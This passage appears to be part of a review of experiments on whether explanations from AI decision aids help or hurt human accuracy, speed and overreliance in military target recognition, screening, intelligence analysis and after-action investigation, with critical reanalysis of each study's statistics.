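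| | Score, no clock | Score, clock | Seconds, no clock | Seconds, clock | Bad advice followed, no clock | Bad advice followed, clock |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 0.66 | 0.51 | 86 | 44 | | |
| Advice first | 0.77 | 0.74 | 76 | 41 | 41% | 59% |
| Own answer first | 0.79 | 0.76 | 79 | 55 | 36% | 44% |
| Mixture | 0.73 | 0.73 | 76 | 54 | 50% | 44% |

Without time pressure, the differences between the three groups with AI could be due to chance. Under time pressure, people who saw the advice first were 14 seconds faster per puzzle than people who answered first, but they also followed more bad advice. The two groups' scores were about the same. Swaroop and colleagues conclude that showing the advice first gives a better tradeoff between accuracy and time under time pressure. Their scoring supports this, since people who saw the advice first earned about 1.08 points a minute, compared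 with 0.83 for those who answered first.

But the scoring is lenient towards answers that follow bad advice. Time pressure made people who saw the advice first follow 18 percentage points more of the bad recommendations. Since 40% of recommendations were bad, that is about seven more bad answers in every 100 puzzles. Some of these still earned half a point, so the average score hardly changed. Targeting has no equivalent of partial credit, and seven more wrong labels could mean seven more attacks on the wrong vehicle.

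People who followed a lot of bad advice in the first ten minutes tended to do so in the next ten as well. They did not significantly outscore both the AI working alone and unaided people with any of the displays, whereas those who followed less bad advice outscored both. On hard puzzles under time pressure, answering before seeing the AI's advice raised the score of the more reliant people in the mixture group from 55% to 70%. On easy puzzles it only slowed them down. A system could in principle detect who is overreliant and delay its advice to them on difficult images. This analysis was exploratory, though, and used data from only part of one group.

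An earlier experiment with 159 people gave weaker results. Swaroop and colleagues switched the clocks on and off every five minutes and found no clear rise in overreliance when the advice came first. People who had worked with the clocks kept working faster after the clocks were removed, which made the timed and untimed periods harder to compare.

Everyone who got advice also got an explanation, so neither experiment shows what the explanations contributed.

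### When an explanation is worth checking

One account of such results is that an explanation helps if checking it takes less effort than doing the task unaided and if the check can reveal an error. The explanations in the alien task were easy to check, but checking them revealed only some errors. Following the rules would expose a wrong medicine, but an inferior medicine would still pass as valid, and a person in a hurry might not look for a better one.

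The account can be put into numbers. Let *p* be the share of the system's labels that are right, *r* the share of its errors that a check reveals, *c* the time a check takes, *u* the time the task takes unaided and *q* a person's unaided accuracy. If people redo the task only when a check reveals an error, and a check never casts doubt on a right label, then

accuracy = *p* + (1 − *p*)·*r*·*q*

average time = *c* + (1 − *p*)·*r*·*u*

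Suppose the system is right on 80% of images, and an unaided analyst takes 10 seconds per image and is right on 85%. If checking the system's explanation takes 4 seconds and reveals half the errors, and the analyst redoes those images unaided, accuracy rises to 88.5% at an average of 5 seconds per image. If the check takes 12 seconds, accuracy is the same but the average is 13 seconds, longer than working unaided. If a 4-second check reveals no errors, accuracy stays at 80%, the same as accepting every answer unchecked. A saliency map that highlights the turret for both a T-72 and a T-62 would reveal almost none of the cases where the system confuses the two.

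A deadline can make people more likely to check the AI's label quickly, because they have less time to identify the target themselves, but it can also make them more likely to skip the check. With 3 seconds per image, the analyst in the example has no time to identify the target unaided or to check the label, and can only guess or accept the label.

*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, by Vasconcelos and colleagues, provides the most direct support for this account. In five studies, 731 people looked for the exits of mazes with help from a simulated AI. The researchers varied the difficulty of the mazes, the difficulty of the explanations and the money at stake, and all three affected overreliance. As the account predicts, explanations reduced overreliance when the maze was hard and the explanation was easy to use. But mazes suit the account unusually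 well, because a person can trace a proposed route and see whether it works. An operator can't check a target identification this way, because a saliency map doesn't prove that a vehicle is a T-72.

Fok and Weld argued in 2023 that explanations help only as far as they let people verify the AI's answer, and that most tasks don't allow easy verification whatever the explanation. They used this to explain results like those of Bansal and colleagues, who in 2021 had people judge the sentiment of reviews and answer law-school admission questions with an AI's help. People and AI did better together than either alone, but explanations didn't increase the gain. The explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's answer whether it was right or wrong.

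Explaining past results this way risks being circular, because whenever an explanation fails, one can say afterwards that it was too hard to check or couldn't reveal the error. Researchers can test the account only if they measure the effort of checking separately or vary it on purpose, as Vasconcelos and colleagues did.

Pooled results give little reason to expect explanations to help in general. In a 2024 meta-analysis of 106 experiments, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone found that people working with AI did about 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but about 0.23 worse than the better of the two alone. Adding explanations made no clear difference. Schemmer and colleagues reached a similar conclusion in their 2022 review. However, both reviews combine tasks in which people could check the explanation with tasks in which they couldn't, so they don't rule out a benefit when people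 can check it.

### Identifying ships with more or less detail

Chan (2017), in *Agent Transparency for Intelligent Target Identification in the Maritime Domain*, tested different amounts of explanation on a naval task. Twenty-seven staff of Australia's Defence Science and Technology Group decided whether vessels on a radar display were friendly, neutral or suspect. Software recommended a label based on a drone's sensor data.

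The simplest display had coloured markers for three kinds of evidence: the vessel's appearance, its speed and course, and its electronic emissions. Green meant no threat, red a possible threat and yellow no information. The second display added written reasons, and the third also added projections of what would happen next. Participants judged 20 vessels with each display. The software was wrong about six of the 20 because it lacked information that participants could see, from the ship's own radar and from the identity signals that vessels broadcast.

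| | Markers only | Plus reasons | Plus reasons and projections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right labels accepted | 84% | 94% | 98% |
| Wrong labels corrected | 83% | 76% | 81% |
| Seconds to accept a right label | 24.8 | 24.0 | 27.4 |
| Seconds to correct a wrong label | 25.6 | 33.1 | 33.0 |

These rates put overall accuracy at about 84% with the simplest display, 88% with the second and 93% with the third, which is one of the better results for explanations in a near-military task. Participants became more willing to accept labels, whether right or wrong, but they also got better at telling the two apart. Their score on the *d*′ scale used in the mine-hunting example rose from 1.99 to 2.66.

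All of the gain came from people accepting correct labels more often. The differences in how often they corrected wrong labels could be due to chance. Each display had only six wrong labels, so a single vessel changes a participant's correction rate by 17 percentage points, and the experiment could have missed a moderate change in either direction. On the cost-of-checking account, the explanations didn't help with errors because they described the evidence the software had, and its mistakes came from missing evidence. A list of the sources the software had not used might have been more useful.

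Correcting a wrong label took about seven seconds longer with written reasons. Chan told participants to be quick but set no deadline. A limit of 30 seconds per vessel would have left enough time for the average acceptance but not for the average correction. A display that works well without a deadline could therefore lead to more overreliance under one, even if it helps people understand the software just as well.

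Participants were mostly well-educated civilians with little or no experience identifying ships. All three displays included a recommendation and some evidence, so the experiment can't show whether the software was better than no software.

Other research on how much detail to show has had mixed results. Chan describes a 2014 experiment by Helldin in which defence personnel classified targets with no aid, with a suggested label, or with a label and its reasoning. The reasoning improved performance but increased decision time and workload. It also put much more information on the screen than the other conditions. In another 2014 experiment, by Rovira and colleagues, showing the context behind an aid's decisions improved performance on a surveillance task only when workload was high. This fits the idea that explanations help by reducing the effort of checking the aid, since there is more effort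 to save when the task is demanding. A Dutch landing-zone study tested interfaces with four levels of detail, but it had eight participants and no significance tests, so it doesn't establish how much detail to show.

### Workload and an inaccurate agent

Chan measured workload with NASA-TLX, a questionnaire on which people rate six aspects of workload, including mental demand, effort and frustration, from 0 to 100. Overall workload did not rise with the amount of detail, although corrections took longer. One possible reason is that participants had more to read but less to work out. A rating given after 20 vessels may also fail to capture extra effort on six of them.

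In *Effects of Explanations and Accuracy on Human Performance and Trust*, Dutta, Josan and colleagues (2025) also varied the AI's accuracy. Thirty people diagnosed anomalies in two sessions, one with explanations and one without. Each person worked with an agent of high, medium or low accuracy. The researchers counted correct diagnoses and timed them, and used surveys to measure trust, workload, confidence and situational awareness.

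With explanations, people performed better, trusted the agent more, were more confident and were more aware of the situation. Dutta and colleagues don't list workload among the effects of explanations. The agent's accuracy did affect workload, as well as performance and confidence.

The agent's accuracy had no significant effect on trust, but with about ten people at each accuracy level, the experiment could easily have missed an effect. If explanations do raise trust and accuracy doesn't, people will trust an inaccurate agent that gives explanations more than an accurate one that gives none.

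### Explanations on request

When explanations appear only on request, operators can read them when it seems worth the time. But an operator who is wrongly sure of a label has no reason to request one.

*Impact of EXplainable AI on Trust Evolution with AI Error Severity* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) compared ways of delivering explanations in simulated baggage screening, which, like target recognition, is a rapid search for dangerous objects in cluttered images. The researchers analysed the responses of 280 people, who each checked 39 X-ray images with an AI that looked for guns, knives and tools. The AI was right about the first 12 bags, wrong about the next three and right about the remaining 24. The three mistakes were either all false alarms or all misses, and the researchers chose bags in which the mistakes would be easy to see. Participants could open a bag to check its contents,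 but lost 10 seconds by doing so.

Some participants got no explanations. The others got either saliency maps or pictures of two similar objects from the training data, shown for every bag, for difficult bags only, or on request.

How explanations were delivered made no clear difference to how often people agreed with the AI, but the kind of explanation did. Among people who got an explanation for every bag or none at all, those shown similar examples agreed most often. This usually helped, because the AI was right about 36 of the 39 bags. But they were also more likely than people with saliency maps to agree with the AI's three mistakes. It is less certain that maps were better than no explanation, because the researchers found no clear difference in how the mistakes affected agreement among the groups with maps, examples and no explanation.

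During the period of mistakes, the odds of opening a bag were about 1.7 times as high for people who had to request explanations as for people who saw them automatically. Asking for explanations may keep people more alert. But Wang and colleagues left out eight of the 79 people in the on-request groups because they hadn't asked for explanations both before and after the mistakes. This removed some of the least curious people from only one side of the comparison.

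People were much more likely to request an explanation for a false alarm than for a miss. This was sensible, because the explanation for a miss was only a sentence saying that the AI had found nothing suspicious. A saliency map can mark a hairdryer that the software mistook for a gun, but it has nothing to mark when the software overlooks a gun. Explanations on request are therefore less likely to help with misses, which are the more dangerous mistake.

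The time pressure was mild. Participants had 30 minutes and a countdown clock for the bags, but the whole session, including questionnaires, averaged about 29 minutes.

*AI Trust and Alignment in High-Stakes Decision-Making Environments* (Smith, Bedoya and colleagues, 2025) reports a pilot study for a DARPA program on delegating difficult decisions to AI. The researchers asked 263 civilians to choose which casualty to treat in written scenarios. Participants then saw a simulated decision-maker make the same choice or the opposite one in a similar scenario, and rated their trust in it. The study compared explanations shown by default, explanations behind a button and no explanations. The researchers describe no deadline and did not measure whether anyone made better decisions.

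People trusted the decision-maker more when it had made the same choice they had, with 1.87 times the odds of a higher trust rating. Showing explanations by default instead of behind a button made almost no difference to trust. Without explanations, the odds of a higher rating were 0.64 times those with the button, but a difference at least that large would appear about 10% of the time if explanations had no effect.

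Smith and colleagues nevertheless count this as support for the idea that explanations raise trust. They also say that explanations mattered most to people who already agreed with the decision-maker, but they estimated a larger effect when people disagreed. Removing explanations multiplied the odds of higher trust by 0.64 when people disagreed with the decision-maker and by about 0.90 when they agreed. The difference between these two figures could be due to chance, so the pilot gives no good reason to prefer any of the three displays.

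### A threat estimate on a soldier's display

Soldiers may have only a few seconds to use a head-worn aid. Gardony, Whitig and Okano (2024), in *Visualizing Uncertain Real Time Threat Information in Augmented Reality Aided Target Recognition*, simulated this in virtual reality with 36 active-duty US soldiers and analysed data from 29. An armed figure walked down a street towards the participant, who had to decide from its camouflage whether it was a friend or an enemy. Some figures wore purely friendly or purely enemy camouflage, and others wore a blend of the two. Participants also had to watch the windows for a civilian.

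In all three conditions, a box surrounded the figure. In two of them, a threat estimate also appeared above it, either as a bar that filled up or as a row of ten dots. Seven filled dots meant roughly a 70% chance that the figure was an enemy. The estimate changed ten times a second and became more accurate as the figure approached. The display showed the software's uncertainty but not the reasons for the estimate, so it is closer to a confidence score than to an explanation.

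There was little evidence that the estimates changed the overall error rate, which camouflage and distance affected much more. Soldiers misidentified 27% of figures in pure camouflage and 48% of those in the most evenly blended patterns. They misidentified 40% of figures that started 75 metres away and 30% of those that started 50 metres away.

The estimates may have changed which mistakes soldiers made. With the box alone, soldiers seemed careful about calling anyone an enemy. For distant figures in pure camouflage, about 18% of their "enemy" answers were wrong, compared with 38% of their "friendly" answers. With the dots, 33% of "enemy" answers and 37% of "friendly" answers were wrong. Gardony and colleagues interpret this loss of caution as greater trust in the software when the target is hard to see.

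A wrong "enemy" answer means shooting at one's own side. The apparent increase in such answers also occurred at long range, where the threat estimates were least accurate. The margins of error are wide enough that the increase could be chance, but overall accuracy alone would not have shown it.

The researchers had added points and a small risk that the figure would shoot or vanish. Average response time was 3.3 seconds, down from 15.7 in their previous study. A programming error delayed some of the recorded times, so they didn't analyse whether the estimates made soldiers faster or slower. Three seconds is long enough to glance at a row of dots, but probably not to compare a saliency map with a moving figure.

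### Intelligence analysts with half an hour

Intelligence analysts usually have more time than a soldier on a street, but they also have more to read. In *The use of artificial intelligence in military intelligence*, Nitzl, Cyran and colleagues (2025) gave German soldiers 30 minutes to use 50 news articles to answer questions about the 2017 poison gas attack in Khan Shaykhun, Syria. About a third were directly useful, and the rest mentioned the attack only in passing or not at all.

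Fourteen soldiers used software with three AI tools. One answered questions in full sentences and cited its sources, one summarised articles, and one tagged the people, places, organisations and times in them. Fifteen others had the same interface with an ordinary keyword search. Most or all of the soldiers were students on a master's course in intelligence. Seven experienced analysts worked without the AI tools or a time limit, and their answers set the standard for scoring.

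The soldiers with AI scored an average of 18.2 points, compared with 11.5 for the others. They did clearly better on questions with short factual answers, such as how many people were injured. On questions that needed an argument or involved conflicting accounts, the difference could have been due to chance. Their ratings of how likely various claims were, on a five-point scale, differed from the experts' by an average of 0.85 steps, compared with 1.04 for the other group.

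The experts took an average of 3 hours and 49 minutes, and Nitzl and colleagues suggest that AI could save time. It probably can, but the comparison with the experts doesn't show how much, because the soldiers with AI had to stop after half an hour and their answers were not as good as the experts'.

The soldiers with AI made better assessments than the others but were no more confident in them. In the US Air Force experiment with boxes on radar images, confidence rose but accuracy didn't. These two results are another reason not to use operators' confidence to measure whether an aid works.

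The experiment tested tools rather than explanations, and the closest thing to an explanation was the list of sources the search tool gave with each answer. An analyst can check a source relatively easily by opening the article and seeing whether it supports the answer. This can reveal an invented claim but not whether the article itself is false, which matters in a case where governments gave opposing accounts of the same attack. Nobody compared the search tool with and without its sources, so their effect is unknown.

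After the experiment, the soldiers who had used the AI tools rated how suitable each was for military analysis on a five-point scale. They gave 4.2 to the summaries, 3.4 to the search and 3.1 to the tagging. Some had planned to use the tags to find relevant articles but gave up when the software labelled people as places. Others saw no use for tags once they had summaries. They most valued a quick way to decide which articles to read. The soldiers had all three tools at once, so their ratings don't show which tool improved their scores. The low rating for tagging had more to do with its mistakes than with any lack of explanation.

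## Explanations after the event: review and investigation

After a mission, a reviewer can spend an hour on a label that the operator had to accept or reject within seconds, and often knows what the vehicle turned out to be. Explanations should be more useful in review, as long as someone kept the right records and the reviewer works methodically.

### A review with fixed questions

The US Army devised the after-action review in the mid-1970s to debrief soldiers after training. Researchers at Oregon State University, with money from DARPA's explainable-AI program, adapted it for judging AI systems. Dodge, Khanna and colleagues (2021), in *After-Action Review for AI (AAR/AI)*, set out seven steps:

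1. A facilitator explains how the review will work and describes the situation.
2. The facilitator explains what the AI is trying to achieve.
3. The reviewer says what should happen next.
4. The reviewer watches what the AI does and describes it.
5. The reviewer says why it happened, then sees the AI's explanation.
6. The reviewer decides whether to let the AI make decisions like this one, and what to change.
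7. After repeating steps 3 to 6 for several decisions, the reviewer sums up what went well and what didn't.

Reviewers commit to their own account before they see the explanation, which should make them less likely to adopt it uncritically. In a first study with 11 students, many said the questions kept their thinking organised.

*Finding AI's Faults with AAR/AI* (Khanna, Dodge and colleagues, 2022) reports a later controlled experiment with 65 people who had played strategy games for at least ten hours but had never taken a class in AI. The participants watched an AI lose a custom game built in StarCraft II. In each round, the AI buys buildings that produce troops, which march down one of two lanes to attack the enemy's bases.

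The game paused at two of the AI's decisions, and participants looked for faults in its reasoning. Everyone saw the same explanation, a diagram of five of the 20 moves the AI had considered. For each move, it showed the reply the AI expected, the positions it predicted and its estimated chance of winning. The diagrams contained ten faults, including a prediction that a damaged base would recover, which the rules don't allow. The faults had occurred naturally, but the researchers exaggerated nine of them because people in trial runs rarely noticed the subtle ones.

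Participants in the AAR/AI group also had to say why the AI acted as it did and what they would change. They could label each problem they found, and they had to finish one row of the diagram before starting another. The other group could search however they liked. For the scores in the table, participants earned half the credit for a fault by marking its location and half by describing it.

| | Explanation with AAR/AI | Explanation alone |
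|---|---|---|
| Participants | 33 | 32 |
| Problems reported per person | 13.2 | 6.3 |
| Credit earned, as a share of all ten faults | 23% | 8% |
| Credit earned per problem reported | 18% | 12% |

The group using AAR/AI found about three times as many faults as the group without it. Khanna and colleagues overstate the difference when they describe the AAR/AI group as almost six times as likely to find any particular fault, because that figure is an odds ratio. Even with AAR/AI, people missed more than three quarters of the faults, and most of their reports were false alarms or repeats.

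The AAR/AI group also spent significantly more time on the task, so some of the gain may come from the extra time. Their workload ratings were not clearly higher, although 14 of the 65 participants didn't complete that questionnaire. Both groups had the explanation, so the experiment shows the value of a structured search, not of the explanation. Alan Fern, who led the project, says in Oregon State University's *Pulling back the curtain on neural networks* that good tools are "only part of the story".

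The method may not work as well for target recognition. The game-playing AI plans ahead, so its explanation contains predictions that a reviewer can check against the rules of the game. An image classifier makes no such predictions, and a saliency map that highlights a turret can't break a rule, so a reviewer has far fewer ways to spot an error. AIhub reports that two of the method's developers were looking for partners, including the military, to test it further.

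### How an investigator's work differs

| | Operator | Investigator |
|---|---|---|
| Time | Seconds or minutes | Days or weeks |
| Cases | A queue of images | One incident, plus any others chosen for comparison |
| True identity of the vehicle | Unknown | Often known |
| Running the model again | Rarely possible | Possible with the right records |

The operator wants to know whether a label is right, whereas the investigator usually knows that it was wrong and wants to know why and whether the error will happen again.

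Investigators know the outcome, so clues that were faint at the time look obvious to them. They also see mainly failures. A saliency map that highlights the ground beside a misidentified truck may not explain the mistake, because the maps of correctly identified trucks may highlight the ground just as often. Investigators have to check those maps too.

Being able to rerun the model is probably the greatest advantage, because it lets reviewers test an explanation. *ReplayRCA* (2026) applies this idea to software agents that have failed at a task. A reviewer names the step where the agent went wrong and a better action. The software restores the exact situation before that step, substitutes the new action and lets the agent carry on alone. It repeats this several times. The reviewer's score is the share of replays in which the agent succeeds, so even a plausible diagnosis scores zero if the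 agent still fails every time.

Rerunning a classifier is simpler because it only has to label one image. But the operator cannot repeat the original decision under the same conditions, because they now know the outcome.

### What has to be recorded

The leader of an Army review plans how to collect data before the exercise starts. A unit that uses ATR needs to do the same, or a later explanation may describe a different calculation from the one that produced the label. At a minimum, it needs to keep:

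- **The raw sensor data**, with the sensor's position, settings and time. A screenshot isn't enough, because the network may have received different numbers from those on the screen.
- **The exact model version**, including any compression. Networks on drones may have to store their numbers less precisely to save power, and Al-Omari, Alyousef and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Trustworthy Defense AI*, warn that this could change their explanations. An explanation from the full-size model back at base might not match the one on the drone.
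- **The preprocessing**, such as cropping, resizing and contrast adjustment. Li and colleagues found that one contrast adjustment changed how much a radar network used the ground around the vehicle.
- **What the screen showed and when**, including the label, the confidence score, any alternatives and any explanation. LIME and RISE involve random choices, so software can redraw the same map later only if it also stored the random numbers.
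- **What the operator did and when**, including requests for explanations, changes of mind, and messages or orders received.

The images that the classifier labels need little storage. A radar chip of 128 × 128 pixels takes about 131 kilobytes at eight bytes per pixel, so 10,000 chips a day would need 1.3 gigabytes. The raw radar echoes take up far more space, and a unit might have to delete them after a few weeks unless someone reports an incident.

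### A hypothetical misidentified vehicle

In a hypothetical case, a drone's radar detects a vehicle on a road at night. At 02:14:10 the operator's screen shows "rocket launcher, 91%". The operator nominates the vehicle as a target at 02:14:16 and opens the saliency map at 02:15:02. The map highlights a long object on the vehicle's back. A strike destroys the vehicle, and in the morning a patrol finds that it was a truck for drilling water wells and that the long object was its folded mast.

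Opening the map sooner would probably not have helped. A folded mast looks much like a set of launch tubes on radar, so the highlight would have seemed consistent with the wrong label. A second radar pass from another angle might have distinguished the two, if there was time.

The investigator has two weeks. She first runs the stored model on the stored data and gets 91% again, which suggests that the records are complete. If she had got 62%, she would have had to find out what was missing before explaining the result.

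She then edits the image. Removing the truck's mast lowers the score for "rocket launcher" only to 85%, while replacing the wet ground around the truck with dry ground lowers it to 30%. The edited images may be unrealistic, so she also runs the model on real images of 200 ordinary trucks. It labels 22 of the 100 trucks on wet ground as launchers, and 3 of the 100 on dry ground. The wet ground was a large part of the problem, although the map had highlighted the mast. The unit can now stop relying on this label after rain until the developer has retrained the model.

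Explaining the label doesn't explain the operator's decision to accept it. In an interview, the operator recalls being convinced by the launch tubes on the saliency map. The operator may be sincere, but the log shows that the map opened 46 seconds after the nomination, so it can't have been the reason. A radio message ten minutes earlier had warned of launchers on that road, which may have mattered more than anything on the screen. If nobody had stored the message or the times, investigators would probably have blamed a misleading map.

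### Reasons found afterwards

The operator's memory in this example is a rationalisation, a reason that someone adopts after making a decision on other grounds. Explanation software makes rationalisation easier because it can supply a plausible reason for almost any label. A commander who approved a strike on a hunch could later point to the highlighted turret. Even a perfectly faithful map doesn't prevent this, because it shows only why the model chose the label.

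A log with exact times can rule out some false accounts of a decision without confirming the true one. If the operator had opened the map before nominating the target, the log would show that the map was on the screen, but not whether it affected the decision. Operators could record their main reason when they decide, perhaps by choosing from a short list. This would be free of hindsight, though people in a hurry may choose whatever sounds most acceptable.

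Software can also supply reasons that the original system never used. *Enabling Rapid Shared Human-AI Mental Model Alignment via the After-Action Review* (2025) describes a review tool that plays back a mission from the human's and the AI's viewpoints side by side. People can ask a language model why the AI acted as it did, and the language model answers using a document that describes how the AI makes decisions. In one example, the AI keeps chopping wood after the team has enough, and the person asks which phase of its decision tree the AI was in.

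That works reasonably well for a decision tree, because the document can list the rules the AI follows. No document can do this for a neural classifier. If the designers intended a classifier to recognise launchers by their tubes, a language model given the manual might reply that it does so, even if the classifier had actually relied on wet ground.

### Asking questions or reading a dashboard

Nguyen, Xuan and colleagues (2026), in *Conversational versus Dashboard Explainable AI for UAV Intrusion Detection*, tested whether a conversational tool helps people audit software after an incident. The software looks for cyberattacks on drones, such as attempts to flood or fake their radio links. The auditor's task is similar to reviewing a target recognition system, because in both cases someone has to decide whether a classifier's output was right.

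The 57 participants all had some background in AI. Each audited the same 20 alerts, 14 of which the software had got right, and recorded a judgement before and after using the assigned display. One group saw only the verdict. Another had a dashboard with SHAP values, counterfactuals, charts of general trends and a tool for changing an input to see whether the verdict changed. The last group could question a language model, which ran the same tools and summarised the results in words.

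| | Verdict only | Dashboard | Conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed with the software | 74% | 86% | 89% |
| Switched from a wrong answer to right advice | 35% | 50% | 48% |
| Kept a right answer against wrong advice | 57% | 29% | 11% |
| Accuracy | 62% | 74% | 71% |

Participants rated the conversation slightly higher than the dashboard for understanding (3.78 against 3.68), usefulness (4.10 against 3.90) and trust (4.23 against 4.20). Nguyen and colleagues conclude that fluent answers may make advice easier to accept without making people check it.

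Both displays improved accuracy, but someone who accepted every verdict without auditing would have scored 70%. Even with every explanation available, auditing added at most four points to that score, and it added only one point for the conversation group.

It's less certain that the conversation was worse than the dashboard, because the reported significance tests compare all three groups at once. With about 19 people in each group and at most six wrong verdicts per person, the gap between 29% and 11% could be due to chance.

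The dashboard also looks better in the overall figures than in the third row of the table. If each judgement was a choice to accept or reject a verdict, the rates of agreement and accuracy imply that people accepted 76% of right verdicts without explanations and 93% with either display. They accepted 70% of wrong verdicts without explanations, 70% with the dashboard and 80% with the conversation. On that calculation, the dashboard helped people recognise right verdicts and did not change how often they accepted wrong ones. The third row counts only cases in which people started out right, but the two results are still hard to reconcile, so the size of the harm is uncertain.

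Interviews from a different field fit Nguyen and colleagues' interpretation. In *Comparing LLM-Based Conversational and Graphical Interfaces for Industrial Decision Tasks* (2026), participants said that dashboards let them see the underlying values, which took more effort but made them more confident. Some worried that a chatbot's answer could sound plausible but be unfounded. An investigator has a further reason to prefer the dashboard, because other people will have to check how the evidence led to the conclusion.

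Like auditors, the participants in Nguyen and colleagues' experiment had to review 20 verdicts without knowing which were wrong. An investigator would usually have fewer verdicts to review and know the true answer. That knowledge would make an investigator unlikely to accept a wrong verdict, but they might still accept a wrong reason for it, which the experiment didn't measure.

### Explaining only some detections

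A system can also run continuously and produce explanations only when they seem worth the delay. Al-Omari and colleagues designed Digital Shield this way. It looks for 12 kinds of object in aerial images, including tanks, artillery, soldiers and civilian vehicles, and processes 35 frames a second on a powerful graphics card. It runs SHAP only in three situations:

- The label belongs to a high-priority class, such as a tank or an aircraft.
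- The confidence score falls in an uncertain range, for example between 0.4 and 0.6.
- The operator asks for an explanation.

The design keeps slow calculations out of the live video. Al-Omari and colleagues report the detector's speed but not how long an explanation takes. If SHAP needed 1,000 runs of the model, as some saliency maps do, each explanation would take about 29 seconds at 35 runs a second. A tank that stayed in view for a minute would appear in 2,100 frames, so the software would also need to recognise it as the same tank to avoid starting a new explanation for each frame.

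The triggers also cover some mistakes better than others. A civilian truck labelled "tank" always gets an explanation, but a tank labelled "civilian vehicle" with 95% confidence gets one only if the operator asks.

Operators have not tested Digital Shield. Al-Omari and colleagues say that the explanations help operators check detections and avoid attacks on their own side, but they leave measuring the effect on accuracy, decision time and confidence to future work. They also do not report how good the explanations are by any measure.

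Explanations on request might be more useful to investigators than to operators. If the system stores the image and the model version for every detection, it can calculate an explanation months later, when a 29-second wait hardly matters. This also helps with the tank that was mislabelled as something harmless, because an investigator who learns of the mistake can request the explanation that nobody requested at the time.

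### Do operators need explanations at all?

Wood (2024), in *Explainable AI in the military domain*, argues that explanations mainly help the engineers who design a system or investigate its failures. The people who deploy the system need to predict what it will do, and Wood thinks they learn to do so by training and working with it.

Wood first sets aside many existing weapons, such as missiles that home in on radar transmitters, because they use little or no AI and their behaviour is easy to understand. When a system acts without human supervision, nobody is there to read an explanation during the mission. Where a person does supervise, a short explanation may leave out the factor that matters, and a full one takes too long to read in combat. Wood also fears that explanations could become a "check box". Commanders might assume that anyone with general training can run an explainable system,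 and put less effort into training people on that particular system.

Wood's model for a better arrangement is a soldier with a combat dog. Nobody can read the dog's mind, but its handler knows when it will behave. An animal psychologist may know more about what drives dogs in general and still be worse at predicting what this one will do. Wood can distinguish six ways his own dog sniffs, and each calls for a different response. When the dog has smelled food, for example, he puts it on a leash. A stranger with a written guide to the six would struggle to use it.

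Much of this fits the evidence from mine hunting, where saliency maps slowed operators without improving their classifications. Wood's worry about a check box is also plausible, though he offers no data on how commanders behave. Digital Shield's designers present its explanations as a basis for trust before any operator has used them, which is the kind of reassurance Wood warns about.

However, the comparison with dogs is weaker than it looks. A handler finds out within seconds whether the dog was right, whereas an image analyst may never learn what a vehicle was. Without that feedback, long experience can make people more confident but no better at predicting errors. Familiarity with accurate software can also make people careless, as Lyell and Coiera's review suggests. Software can also change overnight, which a dog doesn't, so an operator may have a year's experience with a model that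 an update has since replaced. Wood assumes that the system doesn't learn while in service, but it could still be updated between missions.

Wood predicts what his dog will do by working out why it is sniffing, which he judges from the speed of the sniffing. An operator whose screen shows only "T-72, 91%" has no comparable cue. A good explanation might provide one, if the operator had seen enough explanations alongside the true answers to learn which patterns come before a mistake.

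Wood's main historical example, the Vincennes disaster, is also disputed. He quotes an account that blames it partly on "overconfidence in the abilities of the system", and argues that better teamwork would have prevented it but explanations would not. But according to *What is Human in Judgment?*, the crew trusted the system too little, so the case is poor evidence for any particular remedy.

The biggest gap in the argument is that it sharply separates engineers in a laboratory from operators in combat, although operators also train and review past missions. Khanna and colleagues' participants were not engineers, yet with a structured method they found faults that most people missed without it. In Druce and colleagues' StarCraft II experiment, players who studied explanations of earlier games got better at predicting when the AI would do well. Wood wants operators to be able to predict a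 system in this way, and the players learned to do so partly from explanations. Nobody has yet shown the same for image analysts, but a test would be fairly easy. One group of analysts could review a classifier's past mistakes with explanations and another without, and both could then work with the classifier on new images with no explanations shown.
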